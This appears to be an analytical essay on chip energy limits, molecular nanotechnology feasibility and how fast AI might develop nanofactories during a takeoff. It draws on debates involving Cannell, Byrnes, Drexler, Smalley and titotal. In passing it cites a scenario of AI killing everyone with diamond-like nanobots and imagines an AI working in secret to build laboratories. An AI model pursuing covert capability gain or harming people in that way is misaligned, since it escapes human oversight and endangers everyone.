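Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that Cannell was wrong about ordinary wires too. He points out that a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is easier. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, they use roughly a million times as much energy on wires as they need to.

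Closing this gap would require either a different kind of switch or billions of tiny devices to raise the voltage at each transistor. One option is a mechanical switch, a lever that makes and breaks a contact. It could carry hundreds of electron charges instead of one, so a much smaller voltage would move it. Byrnes considers the full saving "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon. He also agrees with Cannell that optical links are unlikely to replace most of the wiring inside chips.

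Another participant tested Cannell's figure for wires against a thick coaxial cable. With one watt of signal going into 100 metres of cable, the theoretical loss was about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a minimum. Such a cable would never fit on a chip, but if Cannell's minimum were a law of physics, it would apply to the cable too. The exchange was part of a prize contest for checking Cannell's claims. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" of it.

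The physicist Jess Riedel had a more basic reason to doubt that the brain is near the limit. He said in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

### Definitions, physics and engineering

Much of the dispute was about whether "limit" meant the best a conventional computer could do or the best that physics allows. The brain could be half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows and still be close to the best that a conventional computer could do in the same space. Cannell thought Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers, because Yudkowsky blamed the brain's inefficiency on the way neurons pump ions. Others thought he meant the limits of physics.

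Cannell seems to have lost the argument about the physics of wires. The cable loses less than the minimum his tile model predicts. The model's agreement with real chips is only weak evidence for it, because Byrnes's ordinary circuit formula gives a similar number at 500 millivolts. The remaining question is whether engineers can make low-voltage switches that are small, fast and reliable enough.

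Cannell's conclusion about conventional chips holds up better than his argument for it. Ho and colleagues used a different method and found a factor of about 200, which is not very far from his 10 to 100.

The conclusion doesn't follow for nanotechnology, because rod logic has no charged wires and a limit on charging them can't rule it out. Cannell would need to show that rods sliding past one another would waste more energy than Drexler calculated, or that nobody could build them. Still, the limit for conventional chips is close enough to the rod-logic figure that nanotechnology might add little computation per joule if those chips reached their limit first. A very large advantage would depend on specialised designs or reversible operation.

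### More computers instead of better ones

None of this determines how many computers could be built. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that a superintelligent AI could build a brain the size of a factory, and that the brain wouldn't need to be efficient. Electricity for a computer that used a thousand times as much power as a human brain, about 20 kilowatts, would cost only $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

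Cannell answered a similar suggestion by saying that chips take time to make and Nvidia wasn't yet producing a million high-end GPUs a year. In 2025 companies installed the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, so even the existing industry has grown a great deal since then. But his answer is about the speed of production, which nanotechnology is supposed to increase, so it gives no reason to think nanotechnology would be useless.

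Cannell also argued that nanomachines could not use much less energy than living cells, because cells already copy DNA with close to the minimum possible energy. Even if he is right, bacteria can double in under an hour, so a factory that only matched their growth rate would still grow far faster than the chip industry.

Cheap production would lower the cost of computing, but not below the cost of the electricity. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, the same computing would cost about an eleventh as much. Reducing the cost further would take cheaper electricity or more efficient chips. Nanotechnology might also make electricity cheaper, if it could produce solar panels as cheaply as computers.

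Forethought uses energy supply to estimate how far the number of chips could grow. It puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3%, so the share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply another 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add a further factor of about a billion.

These gains multiply. If chips became a hundred times as efficient, as Cannell might accept, and AI used a hundred times as much electricity, total computing power would rise 10,000-fold without any new power stations.

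Faster production would also make efficiency more important. If the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 kept doubling as quickly as Drexler's nanofactories, then within about a day, chips no more efficient than the H100 would need all the electricity the world now generates.

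## Could AI develop nanotechnology soon enough to matter?

Nanotechnology could remove manufacturing delays, but developing it would take time, and nobody knows how much time AI would need. Some people think a vast number of superhuman AI researchers could do it in a year or two, while others doubt that a few years would be enough. If it took several years, nanotechnology would come too late for a takeoff lasting a year or less, but in a longer takeoff it could still overtake factories built by robots.

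### Two proposed routes

One proposal is to build rigid machines out of diamond or similar materials. In a process called mechanosynthesis, a tiny arm would hold a tool with a reactive molecule at its tip and press it against an exact spot on the object being built. The molecule would bond to the object, and the arm would pull the empty tool away and reload it. The arm has to be stiff because heat makes every molecule shake, and a floppy arm would often miss its target. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that pursued this approach, describes a factory that might fit on a desk and would need electricity, cooling, and simple raw materials such as propane or acetylene.

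Before this route could produce a computer, researchers would need tools that reliably add atoms to chosen places and remove them. They would then have to build complete moving parts, get enormous numbers of tools to work at once, and debug the computer.

The other proposal starts with proteins or DNA. In living cells, molecular machines called ribosomes link amino acids into chains in the order that a gene specifies, and each chain folds into a protein with a particular shape. Designers who can predict the folding can choose sequences for the shapes they want, including shapes that fit together by themselves. Companies already make DNA to order and cells can produce the proteins, so nobody would have to build the first machine one atom at a time.

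But proteins are soft, and most work in water, so they are bad at holding things in an exact position. It is also unclear how they would make computers. A protein factory that doubled in hours would not improve computer hardware if it could only make more protein. Designers would have to invent a useful computer that proteins or DNA could build, or use the soft machines to make stiffer machines.

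### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley had argued in 2001 that no machine could build things by picking up and placing single atoms. He said it would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and atoms would stick to them.

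Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place. Ribosomes and enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that they work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, but never a crystal of silicon or a piece of copper. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, they would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

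Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together instead of leaving them to collide in a liquid. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's circuits switch.

Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very, very short" list of reactions would work reliably.

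Smalley's claim about water was probably too strong. In a 2004 letter in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but that none had been willing to endorse this argument for them. Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions is harder to answer, because only experiments can show which ones work. His point about silicon also matters for hardware leverage, because even if molecular machines made of protein work very well, they can't directly produce the materials in today's chips.

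Drexler suggested getting around this by combining the two routes. Engineers would first build molecular machines that assemble themselves in a liquid, then use these to gain some control over where reactions happen, and use that control to build more precise machines. They wouldn't have to work with diamond at the start, but they would have to develop several generations of machines, each depending on the one before.

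### What the National Research Council concluded

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in the US National Research Council's official review of American nanotechnology research, answers a question from Congress about whether molecules that assemble themselves could be a practical way to manufacture materials and devices. The committee concluded that they could for simple products. Companies already made membranes and medical sensors this way, and the RNA and roughly 55 proteins of a bacterial ribosome can assemble themselves in a test tube.

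Complex products are harder because simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that N steps all succeed is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Drexler's rod logic illustrates how demanding this is. A volume of solid diamond the size of one of its gates contains about 2,800 atoms. The table is based on the assumptions that a machine places the atoms one at a time and that a single misplaced atom ruins the product.

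| Errors per atom placed | Chance that one gate is perfect | Chance that a million-gate processor is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 1 in a trillion | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | Almost 100% | 76% |

Real factories don't need to be perfect at every step because, as the committee pointed out, they can sort good parts from bad ones before assembling them. With one error in 10,000, a quarter of the gates a nanofactory made would be faulty. It could make the gates separately and throw away the faulty ones, although it would need a way to find them.

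The committee also looked at experiments in which researchers had used a fine probe to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and had inserted single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns this small, but the experiments were slow and very difficult. If the chip industry kept halving the size of its smallest features every five years, factories would reach the atomic scale in about forty years, or around 2046.

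The committee found that Drexler's arguments for nanofactories used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas lacked laboratory demonstrations and the work required tools that did not yet exist. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such factories, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

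### Ten months of work on diamond

One group did try to produce such demonstrations, and *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes what happened to it. Its author, a physicist who simulates materials at the nanometre scale, writes under the pseudonym titotal. The title refers to a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which AI kills everyone with tiny diamond-like machines.

Freitas and Merkle, who had both written about Drexler's molecular computers, were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, and run many tools in parallel by 2023, then to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone in the group worked on theory.

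One of their simulations tested a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms and pressed them onto a diamond surface. Attaching the pair was easy, because it released about 3 electronvolts of energy. Removing the tool took about 5 electronvolts, and the carbon atoms tended to come away with it. The simulated operation failed four times out of five with a germanium-tipped tool and every time with a silicon-tipped one. Tools could also fuse if they touched, or pick up stray hydrogen atoms that made them useless. No one had done an experiment in the meantime, but in a later, more advanced simulation the germanium tool's success rate rose from 20% to 100%, which titotal found hard to believe.

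Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. After ten months it had only a few blurry images of the diamond surface, so it could not have checked whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place. Whenever the probe's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal to repair it, then bring it back. They turned to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. titotal found hardly any research on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013.

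Moriarty told titotal that by 2023 nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, 33 years after IBM's researchers spelled out the company's name in atoms. Most experiments still pushed or slid atoms across a surface, because reliably picking one up and putting it down is much harder. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the LessWrong version of titotal's essay, knew of two or perhaps three private companies working on mechanosynthesis.

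Scanning probes are also extremely slow. A probe that placed one atom every second without a mistake would take about 90 years to build the million-gate processor, which is much simpler than any AI chip. At Drexler's rate of a million reactions a second, one tool would need 47 minutes. Producing a kilogram of diamond in under three hours would still require about 5 million billion tools of that speed working in parallel.

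Research on biological molecules has gone better. One team used a folded DNA structure to attack tumours in mice. Another built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, moves it and releases it when the acidity of the liquid changes. Both are molecular machines, but neither is close to a factory that could make computers.

titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever arrive. Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before. In 1995 Drexler's rough figure was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology no later than 2010. However, these were forecasts of what human researchers would do, and very few humans ended up working on the problem.

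### How AI could speed up the research

The small scale of past research is a reason to think AI could go much faster. We can infer little about what 10,000 teams could do from one team that gave up on diamond after ten months. An AI that controlled plenty of money and equipment could test hundreds of tools and materials at once. It could also divide up the building work. At one atom a second, a single probe would take 32 years to build a first nanofactory of a billion atoms, but a thousand probes working at that rate could build it in twelve days.

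AI could also rule out many bad designs before anyone tested them. It has already transformed the study of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins from their sequences, and other programs design new proteins that laboratories then make. A commenter on LessWrong expected AI only as good as a talented PhD student to make a large difference, because theoretical work would no longer be short of labour, and thought such AI might find a much better shortcut for simulating chemical reactions.

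Living cells show that molecular machines can work and copy themselves, and AI could choose whatever material turned out to be easiest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to titotal that there was perhaps an 80% chance that a diamond nanofactory is physically possible, and 95% if it could be made of anything. titotal put the chance for a diamond one at no more than 10%, but was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible.

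They disagreed much more about time. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that a million superintelligent AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years. He argued that the number of experiments or simulations required could be anywhere across many powers of ten, and that the AIs could do vastly more of both than humanity has done so far, so there was a good chance they would do enough. titotal guessed that they would not. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his number and thought titotal had done the same.

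### Why laboratory work could still take years

Simulating chemical reactions takes an enormous amount of computation. In a common approximate method, the time needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take about a thousand times as long. In one of the most accurate standard methods, it grows with the seventh power, so the same increase takes ten million times as long. High-quality simulations can already run for days or weeks on a supercomputer, according to titotal. Faster methods rely on approximations, and researchers need experiments to find out where those approximations fail.

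AlphaFold learned from a large set of protein structures that laboratories had already measured. No comparable dataset exists for mechanosynthesis tools that place atoms on diamond, so AI would have to create one. This would make the first stage of the research slow, even if the AI learned a lot from each result.

Methods from larger factories may not work at microscopic scale. Most 3D printers melt material and push it through a nozzle. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that a microscopic machine could not do this because it could not keep one part much hotter than the rest.

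titotal also doubts that AI could escape the slow pace of a human laboratory. People have to order equipment, prepare samples, repair instruments and work out why the last experiment failed. AI could replace them with an automated laboratory, but titotal thinks that people would probably need more than a few years to build it. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year, and no more than a few years, with a whole country helping. He also expected people to work much faster if AI told them exactly what to do. Both of them were imagining different circumstances as well as different speeds. titotal had in mind an AI that had to work in secret, which Kokotajlo agreed would be significantly harder.

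Giving up on diamond would make some of these problems easier but create others. Another commenter on titotal's essay explained that a nanofactory would depend on stiffness to work predictably. Softer machines would behave more like cells, in which molecules drift and any step may fail. They would need many other machines to repair damage and recycle waste, so they might be no easier to design.

### Estimating how long AI would take

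Epoch AI argues that disputes like this one persist because researchers have studied how capable AI might become much more carefully than they have studied how hard particular technologies are to develop. The claim that AI could produce nanotechnology within a year or two assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle.

Epoch AI suggests asking how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if a large number of AIs worked on it at human speed, and then at a hundred times human speed. titotal's figure of 60 years can serve as a very rough starting point. Suppose that AI did all the work a hundred times as fast, except for some laboratory time that it could not shorten. If that time made up 1% of the 60 years, AI would need 14 months. At 5% it would need more than three and a half years, and at 20% about twelve and a half. AI could therefore finish in the year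 or two that Cotra expects only if this laboratory time made up no more than about 2% of the 60 years. The share could be that low, because hardly anyone would be working on the problem for most of those years, but nobody has measured it.

Epoch AI thinks careful engineering studies could reduce this uncertainty, and cites people who foresaw a technology by working through the physics. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and one reached space 41 years later. The National Research Council compared Drexler's work to these calculations. The comparison supports the claim that nanofactories are possible more than the claim that they could come quickly. Epoch AI also admits that it picked successful examples.

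Such a study would not need to predict what a superintelligent AI would invent. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the expert-level AIs would need twenty years, smarter ones might still find a quicker method.

### Whether nanotechnology would come before or after takeoff

A commenter on LessWrong described the problem as "a chicken and an egg". AI would need far more computing power than today's computers have to invent nanotechnology, but it would need nanotechnology to build the better computers.

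An AI that needs more computing power to develop nanotechnology can get some of it without nanotechnology, by making better use of the chips it has. Better software might make those chips a thousand times as useful, or much more. Conventional factories could also add chips, though more slowly. And if the main obstacle to developing nanotechnology is a lack of experimental results, more computers would not solve it.

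A more serious objection is that if only AI already far beyond human ability can develop nanotechnology, takeoff must by definition be over before the first nanofactory exists. Nanotechnology would then be a result of takeoff and could not be a precondition for it. Kokotajlo's million AIs are already superintelligent at the start. They might use nanotechnology to become more powerful, but they would have become superintelligent without it.

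A weaker version of the claim about hardware could survive this objection. Perhaps software alone makes AI superhuman, AI then invents nanotechnology, and hardware improves fast only after that. This order of events is not circular. But the hardware would arrive too late to explain how AI became superhuman, which is the reason for asking about hardware leverage during a takeoff.

Nanotechnology could play a larger part if many AIs of roughly human ability were enough to develop it. They could then do so early in the takeoff, and computers built with it could speed up the rest. This would be most plausible if a lack of compute slowed software progress and the takeoff lasted several years. Humans could also develop nanotechnology before the takeoff, but at the present rate of research they would need decades.

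An AI clever enough to invent nanotechnology quickly would probably also be good at solving other manufacturing problems. For nanotechnology to be the only fast route, the AI would have to be able to speed up years of unfamiliar laboratory work but not work on chip factories, which engineers already understand. That claim needs a separate argument, though it could be true because a chip factory is a huge building full of machines from many suppliers, while the first nanofactory might be microscopic.

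### When a late start would catch up

Robot factories could start growing sooner than nanofactories, but nanofactories might grow much faster. Suppose robots are ready immediately and double the yearly output of AI chips every year, starting from the equivalent of 11 million H100s. The first nanofactory appears after D years. At first it makes the equivalent of only one H100 a year, but it and its copies double their output every week.

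The nanofactories need about 23.4 doublings to match the output that the robots started with, and a few more to make up for the robots' growth since then. They overtake the robots at time t, in years, when

52(t − D) − 23.4 = t

which gives

t = (52D + 23.4) ÷ 51

| Years until the first nanofactory | Weeks from then until nanofactories overtake robots | Growth in the robots' output by then |
|---|---|---|
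| 2 | 26 | 6 times |
| 5 | 29 | 47 times |
| 10 | 34 | 1,600 times |

Even after a ten-year delay, nanofactories catch up with the robots in about eight months, but by then the robots have already raised chip output more than a thousandfold. Robots take ten years to achieve a thousandfold increase, while nanofactories take 33 weeks from when the first one appears. Nanofactories therefore reach that level first only if AI develops them in less than about 9.4 years.

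Nanotechnology would have less time to overtake robots if robots became cheaper with experience. If their cost halved with every three doublings of production, ten doublings would take 4.4 years instead of ten. AI would then have to develop nanotechnology within about 3.7 years for nanofactories to reach the same output first. By the end of the fifth year, the robots would be doubling every week, so nanofactories that doubled weekly would never catch up, although real factories probably can't grow that fast.

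The timing depends far more on how long the research takes than on how fast the nanofactories multiply. If they doubled in under three hours, as Drexler calculated, they could reach the thousandfold increase in about four days instead of 33 weeks, but the time saved would hardly matter after five years of research. With weekly doublings, AI would need its first nanofactory within about four months to get a thousandfold increase inside a one-year takeoff. In a four-year takeoff, the research could take up to three years and four months.

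These figures favour both nanotechnology and the robots. They assume that nanofactories can make working computers from their first day and never run short of electricity, and that the robots need no development time and no wait for the first new fabs. If robots that could do all the physical work took three years to arrive, nanofactories would have three more years to reach the thousandfold increase first.
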